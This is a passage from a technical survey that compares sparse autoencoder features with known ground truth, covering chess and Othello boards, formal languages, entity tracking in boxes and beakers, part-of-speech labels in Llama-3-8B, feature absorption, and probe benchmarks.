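| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
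| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The en passant result is the most impressive. This special pawn capture is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside the capturing pawn, and the game record has no symbol for it. Check, by contrast, is marked with a plus sign. A feature that tracked this character, as a feature might track the text "Nf3", would also score 1.00, and the untrained network's low score doesn't rule that out.

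The coverage of 0.96 for "has a queen" is hardly better than the untrained network's 0.93. Players have their queens for most of a typical game, and Karvonen and colleagues note that a property like this can be guessed from the move number. The coverage for "can give check" is no better than the baseline. A feature that is always on would reach 0.52 if the property were true in 35% of positions, a plausible rate.

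SAEs score low on pins and forks, but so do the probes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses that low coverage counts against an SAE only if the model represents the property. Probes scored below 0.95 on six of the 15 groups of properties in the comparison, and the network may not represent those properties linearly.

### Why another SAE found only 9 of 180

An experiment earlier in 2024 had found a much weaker result for Othello. The researchers trained their own version of the network and used linear probes to detect whether each square was empty, held the player's own disc, or held the opponent's. The probes reached an AUC above 0.9 for 180 of these 192 square states. The other 12 belonged to the four central squares, which are never empty. The researchers then looked for single SAE features that passed the same threshold and found only nine. They later raised the number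 to 33 by trying earlier layers and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights.

The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | 9-of-180 experiment | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | One feature with an AUC above 0.9 | Average best F1, or a board rebuilt by all labelled features |
| Square states | Own, opponent's, empty | Own, opponent's |
| Dictionary entries | 1,024 | 4,096 or 8,192 |
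| Activations used to train the SAE | About 21 million, with repeats | 300 million |
| Network's illegal moves | 5% | 0.01% |

**The criterion** explains much of the difference. A feature that is never wrongly on, but is on for only a share $r$ of a property's occurrences, has an AUC of $r + (1-r)/2$, because ties count as half. To pass, it needs $r$ above 0.8. On the toy board, the best of A, B and C has an AUC of 0.75 for each piece, so a dictionary that rebuilds every board would score "0 of 2". Something similar probably happened in the real experiment. One feature was strongest when F2 to F6 all held white discs, and such a feature can't detect most of the positions in which F2 alone is white.

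A sparsity penalty encourages features that represent common groups of discs. Describing a board square by square takes dozens of active features, but an SAE with features for these groups can use fewer.

The coding of squares doesn't explain the better result. Both experiments labelled discs relative to the player to move, so neither repeated the mistake of looking for black and white. The earlier experiment also counted empty squares, and all nine of the features it found detected them. On the list that Karvonen and colleagues used, which leaves out empty squares, its count would have been zero.

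The layer is unlikely to matter much. The files in *chess saes*, the published collection of chess SAEs, are labeled "layer 5", which is the sixth layer when counting from zero. The earlier experiment used "layer 6", which may be the same layer or the next one. Cao and colleagues found that probes on these two layers of Othello-GPT differ in accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. SAEs may be more sensitive to the layer than probes are, since the earlier experiment found more detectors in the middle of the network. But Karvonen and colleagues got their high reconstruction scores from a late layer.

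Differences in the SAE and the network probably explain most of the rest. The earlier SAE was much smaller and was trained on about a fourteenth as many activations. The weaker network seems less important, because another group trained SAEs on the original Othello-GPT and reported results very similar to those of the 9-of-180 experiment.

The scores within the later study support this reading. Its Othello scores of 0.52 and 0.95 differ only because the scoring rule changed, and perhaps because a different SAE was best under each rule. But if the corrected coverage is 0.78, the later study's dictionaries also had fairly good detectors for single squares, which the earlier SAE mostly lacked. Neither study scored its SAEs by the other's rule, so the exact contribution of each difference is unknown.

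*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also compared SAEs with probes on Othello-GPT. It favoured SAEs for studying features that combine several properties, and probes for picking out whatever helps classification. This fits the other results, since a probe finds the squares it was trained to find, while an SAE often groups them differently.

### Brackets, arithmetic and a small English grammar

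Formal languages provide known variables closer to those of ordinary text. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers with 128-dimensional activations on three such languages. Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands. The third is a fragment of English with six parts of speech and ten words for each. More than 99% of the strings each model generated were grammatical.

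Counting the expressions still missing is enough to write a valid Expr string. The count starts at 1, and a symbol that takes $n$ operands adds $n - 1$. In "bin 3 un 5", where "bin" takes two operands and "un" takes one, the count goes from 1 to 2, 1, 1 and 0, when the string is complete.

Menon and colleagues inspected the SAE features by hand, guessed what each stood for, and calculated the correlation between the guess and the feature's strength:

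| Language | Property | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one expression is missing | 0.97 |
| English | Adverb | 1.00 |
| English | Adjective | 0.99 |
| English | Verb | 0.96 |
| English | Conjunction | 0.93 |
| Dyck-2 | At least 11 open brackets | 0.92 |

They report features for every part of speech, though they give no correlations for nouns and pronouns. Individual features capture only parts of the two counting variables. For example, one feature turns on at a depth of 11, but no feature's strength follows the number of open brackets. A tester who checked only for "depth" would have scored this feature low.

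The results depend heavily on the SAE's settings. When the researchers replaced the English model's activations with the output of SAEs that keep the $k$ strongest features, an average of 92% of the generated sentences were still grammatical. Normalising the SAE's inputs and outputs cut this to 0.4%. With a penalty on total feature strength instead of a fixed $k$, the average never exceeded about 1%. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained SAEs on models of the same English grammar and found that the SAE's design also matters. For two standard designs, the best level of sparsity differed between parts of speech, and detection was never perfect. The best features of another design, SpaDE, which activates features according to the activation's distance from learned prototypes, had an F1 of 1.

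Menon and colleagues then tested whether the features affect the model's output. They set a feature to values ranging from its largest observed strength to the negative of that strength, rebuilt the activation and let the model continue. Forcing the "one expression is missing" feature on should make the Expr model stop after one more expression, but in the four examples they show, the model produced exactly the number required (4, 1, 2 and 8) at every setting. Changing the adjective feature also had essentially no effect on the English model, and features for other parts of speech gave similar results.

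The models may still use these variables despite the failures, because other features may carry the same information and remain intact when one is changed. Such redundancy is especially likely for English, because the SAE with the features in the table could use up to 128 features at a time to describe a 128-dimensional activation, which is barely sparse. This explanation is weaker for the Expr feature, whose SAE used at most 16 features at a time.

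The researchers also tried to train for causal effects. Let $g$ be the function from SAE features to the model's output, and let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the feature vectors of two similar tokens in the same sequence. The new loss term is the squared difference between

$$g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\, g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(l_2),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It rewards the SAE when a partial change in its features produces a proportional change in the output.

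With this term, the SAEs for the English model had features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and changing them had the expected effects. Strengthening an adjective feature made nouns more common, as it should in a grammar where only a noun can follow an adjective. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of words changed noticeably.

The new term also limited which variables appeared. In this grammar, what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb is always the same, so those features have a simple relation to the output. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, and the SAEs trained with the new term had no noun feature. For Dyck-2 and Expr, where the model has to keep a count, the researchers found no interpretable features. They offer the method only as a proof of concept.

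### Whose list is it?

All of these scores are limited to a list of properties that the researcher writes, so a feature that represents anything else adds nothing, however accurate or important it is. For example, Karvonen notes that the chess model estimates how skilled the players are, but skill is not on the list, so an SAE feature that tracked it perfectly would not raise either score. A reader of his post asked whether feature 172 might represent a chess opening instead of two separate pieces. That question can't be answered from the scores, because openings aren't on the list either.

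The objection weakens low scores much more than high ones. If a dictionary has an accurate feature for en passant, the match is real even though a person thought of the property. But a dictionary with low coverage may divide the board into different units, so when two SAEs are compared, the one with lower coverage may be closer to the network's own features.

Karvonen replies in a post that the scores are meant to measure only the board, not everything the model does. The board should be present in the model, given the evidence from probes, edits and legal play. Karvonen also concedes that nobody knows the highest coverage an SAE should reach, so a faithful SAE might score well below 1.

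This reply works for board reconstruction. If an activation contains the board and the dictionary's features do not, the SAE has lost information, even if it has found other things. The score also gives credit for any combination of listed properties, so the SAE doesn't have to use single squares as its units. But the score can't show which units are the right ones, because a feature for an opening could receive a dozen piece labels without representing any of those pieces separately.

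The reply is much weaker for coverage, because evidence that the model represents the board isn't evidence that it has one feature per square. Karvonen acknowledges that it is less clear whether the model represents forks and pins at all.

The choice of list matters even more when researchers use it to select the SAE. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess network that imitates players of different skill levels. The paper scores the SAE during training by how well its best features detect 93 labelled chess concepts, stops when the score no longer improves, and keeps the highest-scoring version. The concepts used in its main experiments come from a separate source, which prevents the most direct kind of circularity. But this procedure would discard any accurate features the SAE learned later for anything outside the 93 concepts.

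## Entity-tracking datasets: known state in ordinary language

The networks in the previous two sections learned from game moves, random processes and small formal languages. Entity-tracking datasets provide exact labels for natural models reading English. A program invents a small world, describes it in sentences, changes it step by step, and records the true state after each step. For example:

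> The key is in Box 1, the lamp is in Box 2, the cup and the map are in Box 3. Put the coin into Box 2. Remove the map from Box 3. Move the key in Box 1 to Box 2. Box 2 contains the

| After | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description | key | lamp | cup, map |
| "Put the coin…" | key | lamp, coin | cup, map |
| "Remove the map…" | key | lamp, coin | cup |
| "Move the key…" | empty | lamp, coin, key | cup |

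The model should continue with the lamp, the coin and the key. No sentence lists all three, so copying a phrase isn't enough. A model could keep a record like this table and update it after every sentence. It could also wait for the question and then collect every object that a sentence puts into Box 2. Both methods give the same answer here, but only the first needs a representation of the current state.

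### Beakers and text games

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of entity states in two pretrained models, BART and T5. One dataset, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquids. The other comes from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games with rooms, chests and keys. A player may not have explored everything, so a statement about the game world can be true, false or undetermined.

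The researchers fine-tuned the models to predict the next piece of text, froze them, and trained linear probes on their activations. The probe predicted what the second beaker held at the end from the activations at the words describing its *initial* contents. This is possible because the encoders in BART and T5 let each token draw on later ones. In most current language models, a token can draw only on earlier text, so the activations at the opening description can't contain information about later changes.

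On Alchemy, the probe gave the exact contents of 75.0% of beakers for BART and 75.5% for T5. Always repeating the initial contents would score 62.7%. On TextWorld, the probe was correct for 95–97% of entities.

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) divided the Alchemy cases by difficulty. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the probed beakers still had their initial contents. Another 24.9% started with liquid and ended up empty, which can often be predicted from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held. The probe was right on 86.8% of the cases in these two easy groups. On the remaining 12.4% of cases, where the answer depends on combining the initial contents with later instructions, its accuracy was 3.1%.

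Li, Nye and Andreas had also edited activations. They wrote two texts about the same two beakers. The first text drained the first beaker, and the second text drained the second. They then copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first. T5's next instruction was consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. T5 therefore stores something like "this beaker is empty" and uses it. But draining a beaker is one of the easy cases, so the experiment doesn't show that T5 can combine several changes.

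### Boxes without shortcuts

Kim and Schuster designed their boxes dataset to prevent these shortcuts. It has seven boxes, 100 kinds of object and at most three objects per box. Each scenario applies 12 random operations, and the tester asks about every box at the start and after every operation, for a total of 91 questions. Objects go into boxes at random, so having read that eggs often end up in bowls doesn't help. No operation simply empties a box, so no single word reveals the answer.

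Three variants add further controls. AltForms uses different words in the demonstrations and the test, such as "Container A" in one and "Box 1" in the other. AmbiRef distinguishes a big brain from a small brain but drops the adjective when a box contains only one of them. MoveContents adds instructions to move everything from one box to another without naming the objects. In the last two variants, a reader has to work out what a box contained partway through the text.

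The scoring separates boxes whose contents changed from boxes whose contents didn't, and counts how many operations affected each box. The random baseline is fairly strong, since it guesses only from objects that appeared in the same clauses as the box. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) shows why the separation matters. Adding entities did not make its task harder, because random questions were then more often about entities that had never moved.

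### Performance in 2026

In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that only GPT-3.5 models, whose training data included a lot of code, could track the contents of boxes to any real extent. The best model was right more than 25% of the time after seven changes to a box, while GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reported a similar benefit from training open models on code.

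Those scores are now out of date. *PetriBench* (September 2026) tested models on Petri nets, formal systems in which tokens move between places according to rules. On questions about deadlock, where no further move is possible, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99%, 97% and 92% from the easiest level to the hardest. On other questions, its accuracy fell more as difficulty increased.

Models still do poorly on some tasks. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven frontier models from earlier in the year, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on simulating an environment. With reasoning enabled, they gave the correct configuration on 99–100% of steps that left it unchanged but only 19–25% of steps that changed it. As with Alchemy, the overall score (39–43.5%) hides most of this difference.

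Models can also track much more when they reason before answering. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a tracking capacity of 131 when it answered immediately and 328 when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4 went from 4 to 300, though the second figure is very uncertain (interval 8 to 950). A model that reasons can write the intermediate states down as text, so its success is weak evidence of what a single activation contains. The mechanistic studies below all concern immediate answers.

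### Binding an object to its place

Even when nothing moves, a model has to remember which object goes with which box. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it in texts that place, say, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model marks both members of a pair with the same abstract label, a binding ID. For an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair $k$, the activations are

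$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ vectors represent the name or the country, and the $b$ vectors represent which pair it belongs to. To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose binding ID matches hers.

To test this on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they averaged over many texts to estimate the difference between the first and second binding vectors. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap which country the model pairs with each name. Accuracy, scored against the original text, fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. Swapping the names' binding vectors as well should cancel the effect, and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

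If this account is right, the fact "Alice lives in Paris" exists only as a match between two binding vectors at different tokens, and neither activation contains a feature for it.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a related signal, for the order in which pairs appear, in texts about boxes. Changing it made models give a box different contents. But order alone isn't enough in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and separated three ways of finding the answer. Suppose a text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The researchers copied in the last token's activation from a second text, which put Ann second, paired her with pie, and asked about her. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

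| What the copied activation carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Position: "the second pair" | jam |
| The name in the question: "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself: "pie" | pie |

In a small Gemma model, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the model relied mainly on the other two mechanisms. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

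### Looking up the answer when asked

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when objects do move. They tested Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on texts about objects in boxes, with up to 12 operations and no worked examples in the prompt.

If a model keeps a running record, its activation at the end of the text should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes for this, and others that asked only about the box in the question. They also probed the box number in each operation, where an updated record of that box might appear. For CodeLlama, counting only objects that the text mentions, the results were:

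| What the probe predicts | Where it reads | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which box each object is in | Final "the" | under 30% | – | – |
| Whether an object is in the box asked about | Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Whether an object is in the box just changed | Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |

Chance accuracy is about 12% for the first probe and 50% for the other two. The third probe's 88% accuracy is weak evidence of a running record, because most objects are not in any given box and the probe's precision is only 13%. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with 85% accuracy and 15% precision.

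The probes also gave no evidence that the model applies the operations one after another in successive layers once it has seen the question. If it did, a box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers, but the probes showed no such order, even in texts where the model answered correctly. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the relevant objects from the whole text in parallel.

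They traced how this works for "put" by replacing the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Early heads copy the object's position in the text to the box number. Middle heads pass that position to the same box number in the question and then to the last token. Late heads use the position to find the object and make the model more likely to output its name. The model handles the initial description in much the same way, though partly with different heads, so "put" works like another binding rather than an update to a stored list.

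### Removal from every box at once

Models need a different mechanism to track an object's removal, because the object's name is still in the text. Tang and colleagues found that a "remove" sentence lowers its object's probability relative to the other objects, even when the sentence is about a different box from the one in the question. They proposed that the model tags the object, and they trained probes to classify each object-box pair as absent, present or removed.

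The probes could detect the tag at the object's name and at the box number. Erasing it at the name in early layers made the model list the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model therefore uses a tag that marks an object as removed without specifying which box it was removed from.

On the original dataset this works, because each kind of object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations and tested each on 300 texts:

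| Situation | Object wrongly missing, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly missing, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best layer repaired 59–74% of the failures in the first two situations. It repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's failures in the third, where the model also has to use the order of the operations.

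This is strong evidence for the removal tag, since the mechanism predicted errors that nobody had tested for. The evidence against any running record is weaker. The probes used prompts without examples, and with those prompts CodeLlama answered at most 29% of questions about non-empty boxes correctly, depending on the number of changes. Llama-3.1-70B answered 26–56% correctly without examples, but 57–91% with two. The probes on individual operations also read only the last layer, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers. And the larger model almost never lost the peach, so it must track order to some extent.

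The texts also favour lookup, because every operation names its objects. Tang and colleagues suspect that this explains the contrast with small models that other researchers trained on permutations, which did combine changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues did not use MoveContents, which would be a harder test. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* found a similar dependence on the task in models' written answers. When people moved along a line, models collected one person's moves and added them up, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. The order of the moves doesn't affect the total, but the order of swaps generally does affect the result, and weaker models failed to update the state coherently after swaps.

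### Objects in stories

The boxes texts read more like a program than a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, August 2026) instead uses short stories in which someone tidies a room, moving keys and letters between bags and drawers. The hardest level given to people had three objects and three locations, while models were also tested on a level with four of each.

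The 48 human participants became less accurate as the stories got more complex, from 87.2% to 65.0% when they wrote the answer and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between two answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% at every level of complexity. For smaller models, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, with human-level accuracy already reached at 410 million. Earlier work with boxes had found robust tracking only in models with billions of parameters and extensive training on code.

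Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd choices, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, which rules out guessing from where objects are usually found. A model could still look up the answer without following the rest of the story, because the question is always where one object is, and in the example stories the answer is the destination in the last sentence that moves it. In the simplest examples, the incorrect continuation also names one more container that the story hasn't mentioned, so a preference for repeated words would help a model choose correctly.

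Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their results can't identify the method a model uses. The comparison with people also depends on the conditions, since participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer, whereas a model can look back at every token. The study does show that the scale at which "entity tracking" appears depends heavily on the question asked.

### What an SAE feature could match

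With seven boxes and 100 objects, a tester could define 700 known variables of the form "the key is in Box 2" and look for an SAE feature that matches each one. If the model only looks up an object's location when asked, it may have no such features, and low coverage would not count against the SAE. Editing experiments on Othello gave evidence that the model represents the board state, but there is no comparable evidence for these 700 variables.

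A high score could be just as misleading. At the final "the" in the opening example, a feature might be active exactly when the lamp is in the box the question is about. But the model is then also about to write "lamp", so the feature may represent the coming output. Tang and colleagues' probes were most accurate around the last layers, which fits that reading. To separate the two, a tester could ask a question whose answer isn't the object's name, such as how many things are in the box.

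A feature for the removal tag would raise a similar problem. In the original dataset, it would look like a feature for "no longer in Box 3", because each object is in only one box, and removing it from that box removes it from all of them. The texts with two pills would show that this label is wrong.

No published study appears to have scored SAE features against the changing contents of boxes, beakers or rooms. The closest comparison is *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which scored SAE features against known pairs of a grammatical role and a word, such as "see" as the verb. SAEs trained with the list of pairs matched them well. Ordinary TopK SAEs also reconstructed the activations well, but their features matched the pairs less closely. The pairs are fixed within a sentence, so the test involves no change of state. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*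 (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) lists "context binding" as one class of SAE features that are active on many tokens, but this classification does not show that the features match a known state.

The removal tag would be a good first test. A tester could check whether any SAE feature is active at an object's name exactly when the sentence removes that object. Tang and colleagues have already shown that a linear probe can read this information at the object's name and that erasing it changes the answer. If no feature matched, the SAE would therefore probably be at fault.

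## Annotated corpora: human categories as ground truth

Researchers use labels that people have assigned to test features against categories that no program can compute with certainty, such as whether a word is an adjective, whether a sentence is grammatical, or which part of a protein binds zinc. Human labels aren't necessary for made-up scenarios about boxes and objects, because the program that generates the scenarios can also record where every object is.

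Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set the pattern for such tests. They checked single units of image classifiers against 1,197 concepts, using images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then computed the intersection over union, which is the area shared by these regions and a concept's outlined regions, divided by the total area the two cover. A unit counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04. That threshold is lenient, since it corresponds to an F1 of 0.08, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best published examples reach only 0.30. The fixed activation cut-off partly explains the low scores, because a unit that is on for 0.5% of the image area can't fill a concept that covers 5% of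 it. A control experiment provides better evidence that the matches are meaningful. When Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's 256 units with random mixtures of them, which preserved all the information, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

### Parts of speech in Llama-3-8B

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar test for grammar in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. Their corpus, the GUM treebank, contains 252,284 tokens of English from news, blogs, academic papers and other genres. Annotators gave each token one of 17 part-of-speech tags. The researchers ran the text through Llama-3-8B, took activations from a layer near the end, and encoded them with a public SAE that has 131,072 features.

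For each tag, they trained a linear classifier to separate tokens with that tag from all others, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They ranked the features with positive weights and added them to a group in rank order until 95% of the tokens with the tag activated at least one feature in the group. They call this percentage "coverage", but it is the group's recall, not an average F1.

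The groups vary a lot in size. Coordinating conjunctions such as "and" need about 4 features, prepositions 16, nouns 34 and adjectives about 81. Together the groups contain 498 different features, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier using only these 498 features assigned the correct tag to 87% of tokens, compared with 88% for a classifier using the whole dictionary and 24% for one using randomly chosen features.

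Bondielli and colleagues conclude that parts of speech correspond to groups of features rather than to single ones. The group sizes probably overstate how many features are necessary, because the ranking uses the classifier's weights and not the number of tokens each feature is active on. A feature with a large weight may be active on only a few tokens. Adding one broadly active feature can complete a group, which may be why the groups for nouns are smaller than those for adjectives.

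On held-out text, most groups were still active on at least 95% of the tokens with their tag, but they were also active on many others. To measure this, the researchers calculated a distinctiveness score for each tag $c$:

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}},$$

where $M_{c,c'}$ is the share of tokens with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ is active. The score is 1 if no other group is ever active on those tokens, and 1/17, or 0.06, if all the groups are active equally often. The average was 0.27. In practice, a typical token activates its own group and two or three others, while an interjection activates about ten groups.

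The overlap was worse in a set of short, controlled sentences such as "I see the dog" and "I walk". When the researchers treated every active group as a prediction of its tag, recall was 0.94 but precision was only 0.19, or about four wrong tags for every correct one. The selection procedure makes this likely, since it adds features until a group catches nearly all of its tokens and doesn't check for false alarms. Some features also respond to whatever comes first in a sentence, and first words make up a large part of such short sentences. When the researchers put "1." in front of "I saw the cute cat", the features that had been active on "I" became active on "1" instead.

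A classifier that weighs the same 498 features against one another does well, so the features in combination contain the evidence for a tag despite the low precision.

### How much of this is word identity?

Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a feature that recognises the word "the" will look like a feature for determiners. To check for this, Bondielli and colleagues ran a control task with a random tag for each word. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.54, and they concluded that word identity "plays a minor role". Their own baselines suggest otherwise:

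| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | F1, averaged over tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE features | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations from the same layer | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| SAE features, with random tags | 0.54 | 0.42 |

An embedding is the vector that the model looks up for a token before any layer has processed the context. The embedding of "drink" is the same in "to drink" and "the drink", so a classifier that uses only embeddings can't distinguish the verb from the noun. This classifier still matches the SAE features on both measures.

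The control task misses this because it tests for a different shortcut, memorising an arbitrary tag for each word. Words with similar uses have similar embeddings, so a classifier can learn roughly where the nouns lie and apply that to words it has rarely seen. Random tags remove this advantage, so the drop to 0.54 shows that the classifier does more than memorise. But it can still predict a word's usual tag from the word alone.

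Raw activations score four points higher than embeddings, presumably because they reflect the context. The SAE features show no such gain, although they could match the embeddings' score while making different errors. A fairer test would score only the tokens whose tag differs from the word's most common one. Lamsiyah and colleagues state the general principle that a grammatical feature should follow the grammatical contrast when the words are controlled, whereas a feature for a word may stop activating when that word is replaced. Bondielli and colleagues don't report separate scores for ambiguous words, but they note that the noun and verb groups overlap on pairs like "to drink" and "the drink", as they would if the features represented words. They also concede that a few features for individual forms can cover a category with only a handful of fixed forms, without a grammatical feature.

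### Absorption, measured with exact labels

When a feature for nouns is inactive on some nouns, the annotators may have mislabeled those words. First-letter labels avoid this problem because spelling determines them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption by identifying which SAE features detect a word's first letter in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

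No SAE matched the probes. As in the synthetic tests, SAEs with a higher L0 had better recall and worse precision. One SAE had a feature for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. This feature did not activate on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" activated instead.

The researchers traced the missing letter information to the "short" feature. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But on this word it was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, switching it off had no significant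 effect.

Chanin and colleagues used a toy model to show why training favours this arrangement. They planted four features at right angles to each other. A general feature was present in 25% of activations, and a specific feature was present in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE entry for the general feature turned off whenever the specific feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the general feature's occurrences. The entry for the specific feature pointed along the sum of the two directions. When all four features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

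Both arrangements rebuild the activations without error, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. Let every planted feature have strength 1. With one entry per feature, two entries are on in 5% of activations and one is on in another 20%, for an average total strength of

$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.30.$$

With absorption, only one entry is on at a time, and the total falls to 0.25. This calculation follows the paper's proof, which lets the combined direction be longer than 1. If the designer fixes its length at 1, the combined entry needs a strength of 1.41 and the total is 0.27, still less than 0.30.

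Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its entry sometimes stayed on at 0.22 instead of 1. This counts as a correct detection with a threshold of zero but as a miss with a threshold of 0.3.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, the researchers first collected the features that jointly detect a letter, adding features to a k-sparse probe as long as each one raised its F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps harmless splitting, such as separate features for "L" and "l", from being counted as absorption. They then looked for words that the full probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's features. They counted such a word as absorbed if switching off one other feature affected the spelling answer far more than switching off any other, and that feature's direction had a similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the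 number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher for larger or sparser SAEs. Changing the size or the L0 reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The researchers think their rates are underestimates because the measure misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature stays weakly on. But the measure could also overcount, since roughly one random direction in nine would pass the similarity threshold in this model's 2,304 dimensions. Switching off a feature for "short" might also harm spelling simply because the model loses the information about which word it was given. The researchers ruled this out for "short", but the rate does not include that check for every word.

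Absorption might also explain some of the part-of-speech results. A feature for "dog" could absorb the noun direction and activate on every "dog" token that is a noun, while a general noun feature stays off. Categories with many words would then require large groups of features. Nobody has tested this explanation on the GUM data.

### SAE features against ordinary probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of category than parts of speech and first letters. It collects 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether a sentence is grammatical. It tests whether a classifier trained on SAE features predicts these labels better than one trained on the raw activations.

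For each dataset, they took last-token activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. They chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset and then uses it on new data. They compared the practitioner's test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have favoured the SAEs. SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

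A dictionary of meaningful concepts would leave less to learn, so the researchers tested whether SAE features help more when labels are scarce. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the training labels, but none of these changes gave the SAE probes an average advantage. On eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, such as by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

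Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset when the probes used each feature's maximum over the whole text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random selection of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the ordinary probes access to the whole text too, through a learned weighted average over the tokens, the share dropped to 8.7%.

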